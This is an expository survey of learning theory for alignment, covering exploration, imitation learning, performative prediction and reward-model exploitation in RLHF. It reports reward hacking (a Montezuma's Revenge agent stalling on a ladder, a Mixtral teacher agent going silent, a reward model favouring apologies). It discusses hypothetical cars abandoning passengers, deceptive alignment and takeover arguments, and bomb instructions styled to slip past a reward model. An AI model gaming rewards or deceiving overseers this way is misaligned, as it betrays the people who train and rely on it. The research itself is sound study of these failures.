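Some kinds of reinforcement learning do reduce to regression. The learner doesn't need to explore if it is given data that already cover the situations any policy could reach. Single-step tasks also reduce to regression, because random actions provide all the data the learner needs, as they did with the pictures and the ten buttons. Golowich and colleagues show that regression and single-step learning in a block MDP are equally hard computationally.

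A less obvious case is an environment where the same actions always have the same result. Suppose the robot has four possible moves at each step. There are more than a million sequences of ten moves, but in a building with 20 rooms, many of them must end in the same room. The robot can keep one sequence for each room it can reach and try adding each of the four moves to it, which gives at most 80 sequences to compare at each step. If a regression program can't learn to distinguish the images seen after two sequences, those sequences probably end in the same room, and the robot can drop one.

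This fails when the results of actions are random, because the same sequence may lead to different rooms on different days. The robot has to react to what it sees, so it first has to learn what the images mean.

### Labels that the learner makes for itself

Rohatgi and Foster asked what kind of supervised learning would be enough for exploration in general. They prove that, under a mild technical condition, regression on pairs of observations is both sufficient and necessary for reward-free exploration in block MDPs. If either the regression or the exploration can be done efficiently, so can the other.

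Pairs help because the learner can make its own labels for them. It labels a pair of images 1 if the second followed the first after a certain move. It then replaces the second image with one from another trip and labels the new pair 0. A program that learns to tell real pairs from fake ones has learned how likely each move is to lead to each kind of image. The learner can use this to group images that probably show the same room, then reward itself for reaching each group. This is self-supervised learning used for exploration, much like the world model in Sutton's account of the mind.

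Ordinary regression on single images is enough if the learner can return to any observation it has already seen. It can then make the same move from the same image many times and learn to recognise the results. Such resets are easy in a video game with saved positions, but a robot in a real building usually can't undo what it has done.

Rohatgi and Foster also found a stronger gap than the one from 2024, but in a broader class of environments, where the next image can depend directly on the current room and the robot's move as well as on the next room. They describe a case in which regression takes polynomial time but exploration is intractable, even with resets, under another cryptographic assumption. Their construction again resembles a lock, with a hidden correct action at each step. The result is close to what Golowich and colleagues had called perhaps the strongest one could hope for,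 but it doesn't apply to ordinary block MDPs.

Both classes are special cases of low-rank MDPs. *Breaking the Computational Barrier* (2026) presents an actor–critic algorithm for low-rank MDPs and measures its efficiency by how often it calls a supervised learner and how accurate the learner's answers must be. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the hardness result, because the algorithm assumes a supervised learner that can take any data distribution and any loss function. That may be a much stronger assumption than regression on data that fit a known class.

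### A head start from imitation

Language models trained on reward also face an enormous number of possible sequences, but they have already learned from human text which ones are plausible. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025), Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi examine how much this helps.

To calculate their measure, the coverage coefficient, they divide the probability that the best policy gives each possible response by the probability that the original, or base, model gives it, and take the largest ratio. A high coefficient means poor coverage. For example, if the best policy would always write a certain proof, and the base model writes it once in a million attempts, the coefficient is at least a million.

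In their framework, the number of samples any algorithm must draw from the model grows at least roughly in proportion to this coefficient, up to a limit that depends on how strongly training penalises departures from the base model. Common training methods also need about that many rewards, because they rely on the model producing a good response by chance. But Foster and colleagues designed an algorithm that needs far fewer rewards, by choosing informative responses to score and using the base model to narrow the search.

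Few rewards are enough because the policies have a simple mathematical form, which fits the case where a response's reward is a weighted sum of known features. The score for one response is then evidence about other responses with the same features, which restores some of the off-policy learning that the lock prevented. The remaining difficulty is computation, as in block MDPs. Real language models are more complicated, so Foster and colleagues offer their result only as a starting point for understanding them.

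They also show that, under further assumptions, exploring one step at a time can reduce the computation, which then depends on how well the base model covers each step instead of the whole response. In the lock example, a base model that turns at random gets each turn right with probability ½, so the ratio is 2 at each step but 1,024 for the whole ten-turn sequence. Even without this refinement, a fairly good base model makes a large difference. If it gets each turn right 90 per cent of the time, it will open the lock on about 35 per cent of its attempts.

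## The case that imitation keeps the supervised guarantees

A learner that copies a locksmith doesn't have to search for the combination, nor does it have to search for a solution to any other task that people can demonstrate. In behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, a developer records what a person did in each situation and trains a policy to predict it. The recorded actions serve as labels, so learning to act becomes a supervised learning problem. If the guarantees of supervised learning still hold, developers who want an AI system to act well could have it copy people.

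### Training that leaves the world alone

In *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020) argue that learning from fixed data also avoids the alignment problem, as they define it. They contrast this with the example of a fleet of self-driving cars that keep learning from reward on real roads. The cars are rewarded for avoiding accidents, driving smoothly and keeping to the legal speed. One day they all stop, and when the passengers get out, the cars lock their doors and drive off empty, because passengers interfere with keeping a steady legal speed.

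Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this "strategic" misalignment, because the learner changes the world as part of maximising its reward. They call a harm "agnostic" if it follows from using a system but played no part in training it. Netflix's recommendation system, for example, learned from records of what people watched, and binge viewing emerged only after launch. They class this with methane from cattle, as a side effect that any technology can have.

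Their formal version starts with a verifier, a function that returns 1 if a sequence of world states is acceptable to people and 0 if it isn't. A policy is δ-aligned if the sequences it leads to pass with probability at least 1 − δ. A buffered environment is a simulated world whose states are separate from those of the real world. A learner is non-strategic if it learns in a buffered environment and produces a policy that is δ-aligned there.

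They then prove that learning from data is non-strategic. The training set serves as the buffered environment, each state is a labeled example, and the learner's action is its prediction, which has no effect on which example comes next. Since the verifier sees only the states, not the actions, it gives every policy the same verdict, and every policy passes if the data were acceptable.

The proof is correct, but its conclusion follows mostly from how the terms are defined. A program that labelled every tumour scan "healthy" would pass as easily as an accurate one, because the verifier doesn't check the predictions. The theorem does establish that this kind of training can't favour a policy because of its effects on the world. For example, training a car only on recordings of human drivers wouldn't reward it for getting rid of its passengers. The car could still cause harm on the road, but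 Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues would class that harm as agnostic.

A separate result covers policies that learn from reward in a simulator. A person watches randomly chosen simulated runs of the finished policy, and the policy passes if the person finds nothing wrong with any of them. If the person watches at least ln(1/ν)/δ runs, a policy that isn't δ-aligned passes with probability at most ν. With δ = 0.01 and ν = 0.05, that comes to 300 runs. To detect failures that occur once in a million runs, the person would have to watch about three million.

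Checking simulated runs works only if a person can recognise a bad one, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubt is true in general. In their example, a chatbot trained to make people happy learns that less intelligent people are happier, and gradually makes its users less intelligent. If the simulator doesn't explicitly represent intelligence, the person checking the runs sees only happy users. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also reject reward training in the real world, where producing the runs to check could itself be dangerous.

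### Doing only what people do

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) argues that an AI system that imitates humans well is unlikely to gain total control over humanity and then accept human extinction. No human has ever gained such control, and very few would accept extinction if they had. An AI system that did both would be easy to tell apart from a person, making it a poor imitator, so better training should make such behaviour less likely.

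Cohen and Hutter reply to six arguments that an advanced imitator could still be deadly. David Krueger made one of them in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), arguing that because people plan, a competent imitator should learn to plan and might then pursue goals of its own. As Cohen and Hutter reconstruct the argument, "achieve this goal in the best possible way" is a simpler rule than "achieve it as a person would", so training may find the simpler rule, and the best possible way may involve seizing every available resource. They answer that the imitator has to predict all of its data, in which people plan decently but a bit lazily, and nobody seizes every available resource to complete an ordinary task. A rule that fits ordinary human behaviour in most situations and perfect planning in a few would be more complicated than one that fits human behaviour throughout.

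Another of the six is deceptive alignment, a worry that Evan Hubinger and colleagues raised in 2019. A planner inside the network might imitate people well during training to avoid being changed, then pursue its own goals once the network is in use. Cohen and Hutter point out that the network would also need a part that predicts what a person would do. During training, the planner's only useful job would be to pass on that prediction, so training should replace the planner with something simpler or use its share of the network for something more useful.

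This is a plausible account of what training tends to find, but it isn't a theorem. The basic argument also has a gap, because nobody has ever been in a position to take control of all humanity, so no record shows what a person would do in that position. Cohen and Hutter can partly close the gap, because they note elsewhere in the paper that people can't devise a workable plan for taking over the world, so an imitator wouldn't produce one. That seems right for one imitator working at human speed. It is less reassuring if a company runs a million copies at a hundred times human speed, since the records don't cover anything like that either.

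### How small mistakes add up

Real imitators also make mistakes, and those mistakes affect what they see next. A cloned driver that drifts towards the edge of the road gets a view that careful drivers rarely had, so its training data are little help and it is more likely to make another mistake. The batch guarantee covers only the situations the expert got into.

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out in 2010 how bad this can get, and Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, re-examine their result. Suppose a task has T steps, and each step can cost at most 1. In the situations that the expert meets, the cloned policy picks a wrong action with probability ε at each step. In the worst case, it never recovers from its first mistake and loses 1 at that step and at every later one. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is at most ε, and it then costs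 at most T − t + 1. Adding these up gives:

expected loss ≤ ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

The loss can therefore grow with the square of the number of steps, and researchers usually quote the bound as εT². If the error rate ε is 0.01 and the number of steps T is 100, the bound is 100, which is the largest possible loss, so it guarantees nothing. The exact sum is 50.5. If the policy makes mistakes independently at each step, the worst-case loss is about 37. A supervised learner that sorted 100 unrelated pictures with the same error rate would lose 1.

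The DAgger algorithm, which Ross and colleagues published in 2011, collects labels for situations where the cloned driver has none. The learner acts, the expert says what they would have done in each situation the learner reached, and the learner trains again with these labels added to its data. It can then learn how to steer back from the edge of the road.

DAgger's bound depends on μ, the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the learner's error rate is ε in the situations it reaches itself, each step adds at most εμ to the expected loss, so the total is at most μεT. With μ = 2 and the same numbers as before, the expected loss is at most 2. But if a mistake can't be undone, such as driving the car over a cliff, μ can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again.

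DAgger also needs an expert who will label thousands of situations, including ones no expert would get into, and a learner that can enter those situations safely. The expert's labels remove the need to search for good actions, but the learner's behaviour now affects its training data, so it no longer learns from a fixed distribution.

### Counting mistakes by the run

Foster and colleagues asked whether behaviour cloning needs this help. Consider runs of 100 steps and a policy with an average error of 1 per cent per step. The policy might be wrong at every step of 1 per cent of the runs, in which case it loses at most 1 on average. Or its mistakes might be scattered at random, in which case 63 per cent of runs contain at least one and the average loss can reach 37. An analysis based only on the error per step has to allow for the scattered mistakes.

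They therefore analyse whole runs, for a learner that minimises the log loss. If the policy gives probability p to the action the expert took, the loss for that step is ln(1/p), which is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The losses over a run add up to ln(1/P), where P is the probability the policy gives to the expert's whole sequence of actions. Minimising the log loss therefore means choosing the policy that makes the recorded runs as a whole most probable. Language models learn to predict the next word in the same way.

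If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, the learner sees exactly what the expert would have seen until it first does something different. The chance that it departs from the expert somewhere in a run is therefore the same whether the expert or the learner is in control. Foster and colleagues show that this chance shrinks in proportion to the number of recorded runs, n. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most

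8R ln(2|Π|/δ)/n

where |Π| is the number of candidate policies and R is the most that a whole run can cost. With 1,024 policies and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 85R/n. So 8,500 recorded runs are enough to keep the loss below 1 per cent of R, whether a run has ten steps or ten thousand. In the example with 100 steps, R is 100 and the loss is at most 1.

The result requires that one of the candidate policies match the expert exactly and that the learner use much the same policy at every step. If the learner could choose separately among 1,024 rules for each of 100 steps, ln|Π| would rise from about 7 to 693, and the advantage over the older bound would disappear. Neural networks usually meet the second condition because they use the same connections at every step.

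The expert must also be consistent. If the expert's choices are partly random, as people's usually are, the guaranteed loss shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as much data. In the worst case, when every step can add to the loss, the number of runs needed grows with T² again. DAgger and similar methods can't avoid this in general, but Foster and colleagues construct special cases in which asking the expert helps a great deal, such as a task whose first step is very hard to copy but whose second step makes it easy to correct a mistake.

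The researchers tested the theory on a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, among other tasks. As the theory predicts, longer runs didn't make the imitator noticeably worse. But the experts were neural networks, and the researchers deliberately gave each imitator the same design as its expert to ensure that it could match the expert. Nobody can ensure that an imitator could match a human expert.

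### When no candidate matches the person

A person may act on things the record leaves out. A driving record might include the camera images but not the siren that made the driver pull over. A language model may also be too small to represent everything people write.

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) study this problem for next-word prediction, which they treat as a special case of behaviour cloning, in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. They measure error by a distance that is 0 if the model and the source produce every text with the same probability, and 2 if they never produce the same text. If the model class contains the source, next-word training with log loss brings the distance down to 0 as the data increase, and the length of the texts needn't matter. If the class doesn't contain the source, the error can grow in proportion to length.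 For example, ignoring constant factors, next-word training might produce a model with an error of about 0.1 on texts of 1,000 words when the best model in the class has an error of 0.0001.

The data contain enough information to avoid this growth in error with length. Rohatgi and colleagues show that a known statistical method stays within a constant factor of the best model at any length, but it takes too much computation to be practical. Any training method that adds up a separate loss for each word can have error that grows with length. They also prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can avoid such growth altogether, even for a simplified kind of language model.

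These are worst cases, and the paper doesn't measure how quickly trained language models go wrong. A larger model may also imitate human writing closely enough that its error stays small even when multiplied by the length of a long text. But the result means that developers can't rely on Foster and colleagues' bound for a model that imitates people, because no theorem shows that one of the candidate policies matches a person.

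### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

The older theorems on imitation also assume that the learner can restart. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, point out that this assumption fits a driver who gets a new car after every crash, but not a driver who has only one. Their imitator has to learn in a single run, so it is cautious from the start.

The imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the person it imitates, and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models gives it. When the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the imitator uses the remaining probability to ask the person to choose. Suppose it stands in for a travel agent who recommends restaurants. Under one plausible model, she picks a vegetarian restaurant for a certain client with probability 2/3, and under another, with probability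 1/3. The imitator then picks a vegetarian restaurant, picks another kind, or asks her, each with probability 1/3. As her answers rule out models, it asks less often.

Cohen and colleagues simulated such an agent with three clients, who quit if the recommendations clearly didn't suit them. The imitator started with about half a million possible models of the agent. Over 32,768 time steps, which would include about 12,300 requests, it asked the agent for help 487 times on average, and no client ever quit.

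Cohen and colleagues also prove that the imitator asks questions less often over time, and that an event that would be extremely unlikely with the person in charge remains unlikely with the imitator in charge. The second result is a formal counterpart to the argument that a good imitator wouldn't do what no person has done. The theorem again requires that one of the models be exactly right, which they admit is often unrealistic. It also requires that the world respond to an action in the same way whether the person or the imitator chose it.

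The bounds are also extremely loose. One limits the sum, over all time steps, of the cubed probability of asking. If the imitator in the restaurant example starts by giving every model equal weight, the limit is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, although the sum over 32,768 steps can't exceed 32,768. The simulation is much better evidence than the theorem that the method works.

Most advanced language models are not pure imitators, because developers later train them on reward. Developers often penalise the model for straying from the predictive model it started as. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that this penalty doesn't preserve the safety of imitation. A predictor that is unsure what a person would do has to give some probability to many actions, including bad ones, so the penalty for taking them is small. Cohen and colleagues expect a reward learner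 to exploit this, and suggest basing the penalty on an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain.

### Predictions that change what they predict

The theorem of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues applies only when predictions don't affect the data. This is true during a single round of training, but developers often retrain a model on data collected while people were using it. In 2020, Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term "performative prediction" for predictions that influence the outcome they are meant to predict.

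Suppose a streaming service predicts what share of viewers will want to watch another episode of a show, and promotes the show more if the prediction is higher. Without promotion, 30 per cent would want to. With promotion based on prediction p, the share is 0.3 + 0.5p. The first model learns from old records and predicts 30 per cent. Once the service uses it, the share rises to 45 per cent. A second model, trained on the new records, predicts 45 per cent, which raises the share to 52.5 per cent. After enough rounds of retraining, both the prediction and the share settle at 60 per cent.

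Every round was ordinary supervised learning on fixed data, and the final model is perfectly accurate. Yet retraining doubled the share of viewers who keep watching, an outcome nobody chose. If promotion had twice the effect, everyone would watch another episode after the third launch.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues could still call this agnostic, because each model learned from data that its predecessor had influenced, so it gained nothing from changing its own viewers. But also in 2020, David Krueger and colleagues studied learners that can gain by shifting their own data. A small change to the example produces such a learner. Suppose the service tries two versions on separate groups of viewers and keeps whichever predicts better over the following year. One version leaves its viewers as they were, with 30 per cent watching another episode. The other promotes shows so heavily that 95 per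 cent do. Even if both predict these shares exactly, the average squared error for individual viewers is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 in the first group and 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 in the second. The service keeps the second version because it made its viewers more predictable.

Both versions could have come from supervised learning, but choosing between them is also a kind of optimisation, and it favours the version that changed the world more. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this strategic. Their proof fails here because the choice of model now affects which examples come next. The theorem's guarantee still holds for each round of training with its data held fixed, but it doesn't cover the sequence of rounds or the choice of which version to keep.

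Retraining also weakens the safety argument for imitation. If the new records include actions that an earlier version took, the next version is partly copying a machine, so the fact that no person has ever done something is no longer a reason to think that the model won't do it. The imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed avoids this problem because it learns only from the steps at which the person chose the action. The streaming service could take a similar precaution by comparing its two versions on records from before either was launched. But those records go out of date, and the more people use a model, the harder it is to find new data that it hasn't influenced.

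## Why an accurate reward model can still train a bad policy

Imitation limits a system to what people can demonstrate, so developers who want more ask people to judge its answers instead. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed training a reward model on these judgements to learn what to achieve, and using its scores to train a policy to achieve it. The reward model is trained by supervised learning, so the usual guarantees apply to it. The policy is trained by reinforcement learning, which pushes it towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including answers it scores too highly.

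### Learning a reward from comparisons

For language models, this approach is known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It has three steps:

1. People see two responses to the same prompt and say which they prefer. Both usually come from a reference policy, a model that has so far learned only by imitation.
2. Developers fit a reward model, a network that gives each response a score, to these comparisons.
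3. They train a policy by reinforcement learning to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

The second step needs an assumption about how people's choices depend on the reward r. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which exp(x) means eˣ:

P(A chosen over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If two responses have the same reward, people choose each half the time. A response wins 73 per cent of the time if its reward is higher by 1, and 95 per cent of the time if its reward is higher by 3. Training minimises the log loss on people's actual choices. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) applies the same formula to stretches of behaviour, each scored by the sum of its rewards.

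Bradley–Terry is a behavioural model, so it can be wrong in the same ways as the models used to infer values from behaviour. If it is right, the second step is ordinary supervised learning, and developers can test the reward model on comparisons they held back. Jiang and Xie (2025) explain in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* that this kind of test is the foundation of supervised learning's guarantees. With 10,000 held-back comparisons, there is a 95 per cent chance that the measured error rate is within about 1.4 percentage points of the true rate on further comparisons from the same source. But the third step changes which responses the reward model has to score, and the test doesn't cover the new ones.

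### An error on one response in a thousand

Suppose the reward model overrates 0.1 per cent of responses in the training distribution by 1 point and is exact everywhere else. Its mean error is 0.001 points. A developer who checked 1,000 random responses would have a 37 per cent chance of finding no error. But training favours responses with high scores, including the overrated ones. If the policy comes to produce only overrated responses, the reward model's mean error on the policy's responses is 1 point.

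A general bound shows how bad this can get. Write D(x) for the probability of response x in the training data and P(x) for its probability under the policy. Then:

error under the policy = Σ P(x)·error(x) = Σ (P(x)/D(x))·D(x)·error(x) ≤ C × error on the data

C is the largest value of the ratio P(x)/D(x). It resembles the coverage coefficient that limits exploration from a base model, but it compares the data with the policy being scored instead of the best policy. If the policy's responses are spread over the overrated region in the same proportions as the data, C is 1/0.001 = 1,000. The bound is then 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, which equals the error. With a C of 10, the error could be at most 0.01. If the policy can produce a response that has no chance of appearing in the data, C is infinite and there is no finite bound on the error.

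Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a version that depends on a kind of average of the ratio instead of its largest value. They separate two reasons this average can be large. People may use the system for different prompts from those in the training data, and the policy may respond differently to the same prompts. The two effects can multiply, so a coefficient of 3 for the prompts and 10 for the policy allows a total of 30.

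In practice the ratio can be very large. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) cites an earlier RLHF experiment in which the average ratio between the trained policy and its starting point exceeded e²⁵, or about 72 billion. Small changes can produce a ratio this large because the probabilities of successive tokens (words and parts of words) multiply. Making each token 10 per cent more likely is enough to reach e²⁵ in a response of 263 tokens. Such a ratio makes the bound useless, but the reward model may still be right about the new responses, since a network can be right about responses unlike any in its training data.

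### Stuck on the ladder

A policy can also move away from the training data by spending too long in an ordinary situation. Van Roy gives a three-state example, which we can picture as a game. The player wanders for an average of 100 steps before finding a ladder, spends one step on it for a reward of -1, collects a key for a reward of 20, and returns to the start. A full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step.

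Now suppose the reward model gives the ladder +1 instead of −1, because people liked seeing the player get close to the key. In the rounds that people judged, the player was on the ladder for only one step in 102, so the mean error is just 0.02. Under the reward model, staying on the ladder earns 1 per step, while completing a round earns about 0.21. A policy that maximises these scores therefore stays on the ladder forever, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result. For this policy, the ratio C is 102 and the mean error is 2, up from 0.02.

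This happened in an early experiment with the game Montezuma's Revenge, where the trained player stalled at the top of a ladder on the way to a key. Van Roy blames the assumption that people judge a clip only by the rewards inside it, when they also consider where it seems to be leading. A reward model can predict such choices well and still reward a step toward the goal as if it were the goal. He describes an alternative formula that adds the estimated value of the clip's final state to its score. This corrects that systematic error, but not mistakes about things that hardly appear in the data.

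### When training data are safe

Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, ask when a low average error guarantees a good policy. They measure two things:

- The expected error is the reward model's average distance from the true reward on the training distribution, as a share of the true reward's range.
- Regret measures how much worse a policy is than the best one, on a scale from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst.

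A training distribution is called safe if every reward model with an expected error of at most ε leads to a policy with regret below L. It is unsafe if even one reward model meets the error limit but the policy that maximizes its reward has regret of L or more. This is called an error–regret mismatch.

The paper's first theorem is encouraging. It shows that if every action in every situation has a nonzero probability of appearing in the data, then for any L above 0, a small enough ε makes the distribution safe. This is because a reward model with a small enough average error must be nearly right everywhere.

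But ε may have to be tiny. For a single prompt, their sufficient condition simplifies to

ε < m·L/√2

where m is the probability of the rarest response. With 10,000 equally likely responses and a regret limit of 0.1, the average error has to be below about 7 millionths of the reward's range. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can write about 10⁹⁴ different responses of 20 tokens, so the rarest has a probability of at most 10⁻⁹⁴. No amount of testing could confirm an error that small. Fluri and colleagues also show that the condition is within a factor of √2 of the best possible.

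In practice, developers have to accept a fixed ε. A distribution is then unsafe if there is a bad policy whose situations and actions together make up less than ε of the data. The proof, much like the example of the overrated 0.1 per cent, starts with the true reward and raises it for everything the bad policy does until that policy scores best. This barely changes the average error, because the data contain so little of what the bad policy does.

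Fluri and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. It could give the instructions in countless styles, such as with a cat emoji in place of every space. People may have marked down many ordinary bomb instructions without ever seeing the cat emoji version. If there are enough styles, no choice of data distribution is safe. For example, if ε is 0.01 and there are a hundred harmful styles that don't overlap, at least one of them must make up 1 per cent or less of the data.

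These are worst-case results. A network that had learned to score bomb instructions low in plain English might well score the cat version low too. The theorems also leave out how likely training is to produce the bad reward model. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge this and call their results weak evidence that current methods are not mature enough for high-stakes use. The theorems do show that a low average error does not by itself guarantee a good policy.

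### A penalty for moving away

The usual remedy is to penalise the policy for moving away from the reference policy. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, training then maximises the average of

r(x) − β·ln(P(x)/P₀(x))

over the policy's responses, where r(x) is the reward model's score, P₀(x) is the probability that the reference policy gives to response x, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measured in nats. It is 0 if the two policies are the same. A policy that has moved wholly into the overrated 0.1 per cent has a divergence of at least ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats.

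The best policy under this rule multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r(x)/β) and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the overrated responses score 1, all others score 0, and the reference policy produces the overrated ones 0.1 per cent of the time:

| Penalty strength β | Share of overrated responses after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% |
| 0.5 | 0.73% |
| 0.2 | 12.9% |
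| 0.1 | 95.7% |

A strong penalty limits the damage. But the shares would be the same if those responses really were better by 1, so a penalty strong enough to block the mistake would also block a genuine improvement. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" because it restricts the policy without repairing the reward model. It also reports that some recent large training runs have dropped the penalty. At least one of those runs used fixed rules to assign rewards, so the policy had no learned reward model to exploit.

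Fluri and colleagues extend their theorems to training with a penalty. If the data cover everything and the error is small enough, the trained policy is guaranteed to have less regret than the reference policy, unless the reference policy was already the best choice under the true reward and the penalty. This guarantees only some improvement. For a fixed error limit, the distribution can still be unsafe, and they prove this specifically for RLHF with the Bradley–Terry model and the KL penalty. There, the distribution is unsafe if every prompt has a bad response that the reference policy is sufficiently unlikely to give.

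The penalty doesn't prevent this because it grows only with the logarithm of a response's rarity. With β = 0.1, the penalty for always giving a one-in-a-million response is about 1.4. If the response's true reward is 1 lower than that of the alternatives, the reward model has to overrate it by a little over 2.4 for training to favor it, which adds only about 2.4 millionths to the mean error. For a one-in-a-trillion response, the penalty doubles, while the effect on the mean error becomes hundreds of thousands of times smaller.

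This argument depends on the reward model's scores having no upper limit. If the scores can differ by at most 1, the penalty keeps the ratio between the trained policy and the reference policy below exp(1/β). With β = 0.5, this limit is about 7.4, so a mean error of 0.001 under the reference policy can grow to at most 0.0074 under the trained policy. With β = 0.1, the limit is about 22,000, which is too high to be useful. Limiting the scores therefore restores a useful guarantee only when the penalty is strong enough to keep the trained policy close to the reference policy.

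### Silence for twenty nats

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues object that the reference policy only approximates the people it imitates. Suppose a person would never delete a client's files, but the imitator is uncertain and assigns deletion a probability of one in a thousand. A policy with the same probabilities as the imitator has a KL divergence of 0 from it but an infinite divergence from the person, because the policy sometimes deletes the files and the person never would. Staying close to an imitator therefore doesn't ensure that a policy stays close to the person.

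Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every possible program for predicting a person and gives more weight to shorter ones. If a program predicts the person well, adding an instruction to pursue maximum reward after some event that has never happened creates a second program that fits the records equally well. The records therefore can't lower the second program's weight relative to the first. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so if the added instruction takes 100 bits, a policy that follows it has a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most about 69 nats, however long it acts. Collecting more records helps very slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues compare this to the unprecedented road conditions that self-driving cars meet despite enormous datasets.

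They also ran an experiment with Mixtral, a language model much weaker than today's. The agent played a teacher and earned more reward the more positive the student's replies sounded. Mixtral played the student and was also the reference policy. They gave the agent a KL budget for each 256-token conversation instead of a penalty.

With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student also said nothing, which counted as neutral and earned 0.5 out of 1. The agent used most of its budget in the first few turns. Once the conversation was silent, the reference policy also predicted silence, so staying silent used almost none of the budget. With 10 nats, the agent stayed silent only part of the time. GPT-3.5, acting as the judge, rated Mixtral's original teaching better in 89 per cent of comparisons with the 20-nat agents and 85 per cent of those with the 10-nat agents.

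With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the reference policy does only once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers are persistently silent even that often. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the agents were silent at least as often, even though the average divergence per token was smaller. Developers who look only at the per-token average could therefore miss how much the policy has changed.

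The researchers used only six trained agents, after discarding a seventh that had learned too little, and a silent teacher is not a catastrophe. The theorem is also about an imitator that nobody could build. But the experiment shows how an agent can accept a one-off disadvantage in exchange for a lasting change in behaviour.

Cohen and colleagues would instead measure how far the policy diverges from a cautious imitator, which asks for help when its models of the person make different predictions. If one of those models is right, the policy is at least as close to the person as it is to this imitator. However, the agent must sometimes wait for an answer, and it may never learn to do much that people wouldn't. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for large language models.

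### Fresh labels

Another approach is to keep asking people to judge the policy's own responses. Leike and colleagues recommended this in 2018, after early experiments with Atari games. When researchers froze a reward model and trained a new agent on it, the agent's score from the reward model rose while its real game score collapsed. If people keep labelling what the agent does, they can correct the flaws it has found in the reward model.

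In the example of the overrated 0.1 per cent, suppose the policy now produces only those overrated responses, and the developers take half of their new training data from the policy and half from the old source. Overrated responses then make up about half the data, so the old reward model's mean error rises from 0.001 to about 0.5, which is easy to notice, and the ratio C falls from 1,000 to about 2. Tang and colleagues' bound also supports this strategy, because it gets tighter as the labelled data get closer to the policy's responses, although they don't derive how many labels to collect.

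This is much like DAgger, in which an expert labels the situations that an imitator gets into, and it has similar drawbacks. People have to keep working for as long as the policy keeps changing, because correcting one flaw may only lead the policy to another. They also have to recheck the guarantee after every round, since each new policy produces a new distribution. And they can mark down a bad response only after the policy has given it, at least in a test, and only if they can tell that it is bad.

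Van Roy suggests that when the system is unsure what people want, it should ask before it acts. This would reduce the number of labels needed and might prevent some harm, but the system would have to recognise its own uncertainty, and it wouldn't ask when its reward model was confidently wrong.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The paper's remedy is to keep adapting the reward model during training using the policy's internal states, which change as the policy changes. These states may show that the policy has started to exploit a pattern, but only people can supply new information about whether they want the apology.

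### Pessimism where data are thin

Developers can also make the reward model cautious about responses it knows little about. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) shows why this helps, by splitting a policy's shortfall into two errors. Leaving the penalty aside, suppose training finds the policy with the highest score. Then, for any good policy that training could have chosen instead:

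shortfall ≤ (how much the model underrates the good policy) + (how much it overrates the chosen one)

Suppose a good policy is worth 0.8 but the reward model scores it 0.7, while a bad policy is worth 0.3 but scores 0.9. Training selects the bad policy because it scores higher. The bound on the shortfall is the good policy's underrating plus the bad policy's overrating, or 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7, and the actual shortfall is 0.5. The overrating is the dangerous error because training favors policies with high scores, including those that score higher than they should.

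A pessimistic reward model gives each response the lowest reward that is plausible given the data. If people have compared a response with others thousands of times, its reward might lie between 0.68 and 0.72, so the model gives it 0.68. A response unlike any they have seen might have any reward from 0 to 1, so the model gives it 0. If these lower limits are correct, the model never overestimates a reward and the second term disappears. The first term is small if the data contain many responses like those the good policy gives.

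*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* calls pessimism the standard way to handle data that can't cover all prompts. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a pessimistic reward model and then optimises the policy on it without a KL penalty. According to the paper's theorem, the resulting policy performs about as well as any policy in a comparison class that the data cover well.

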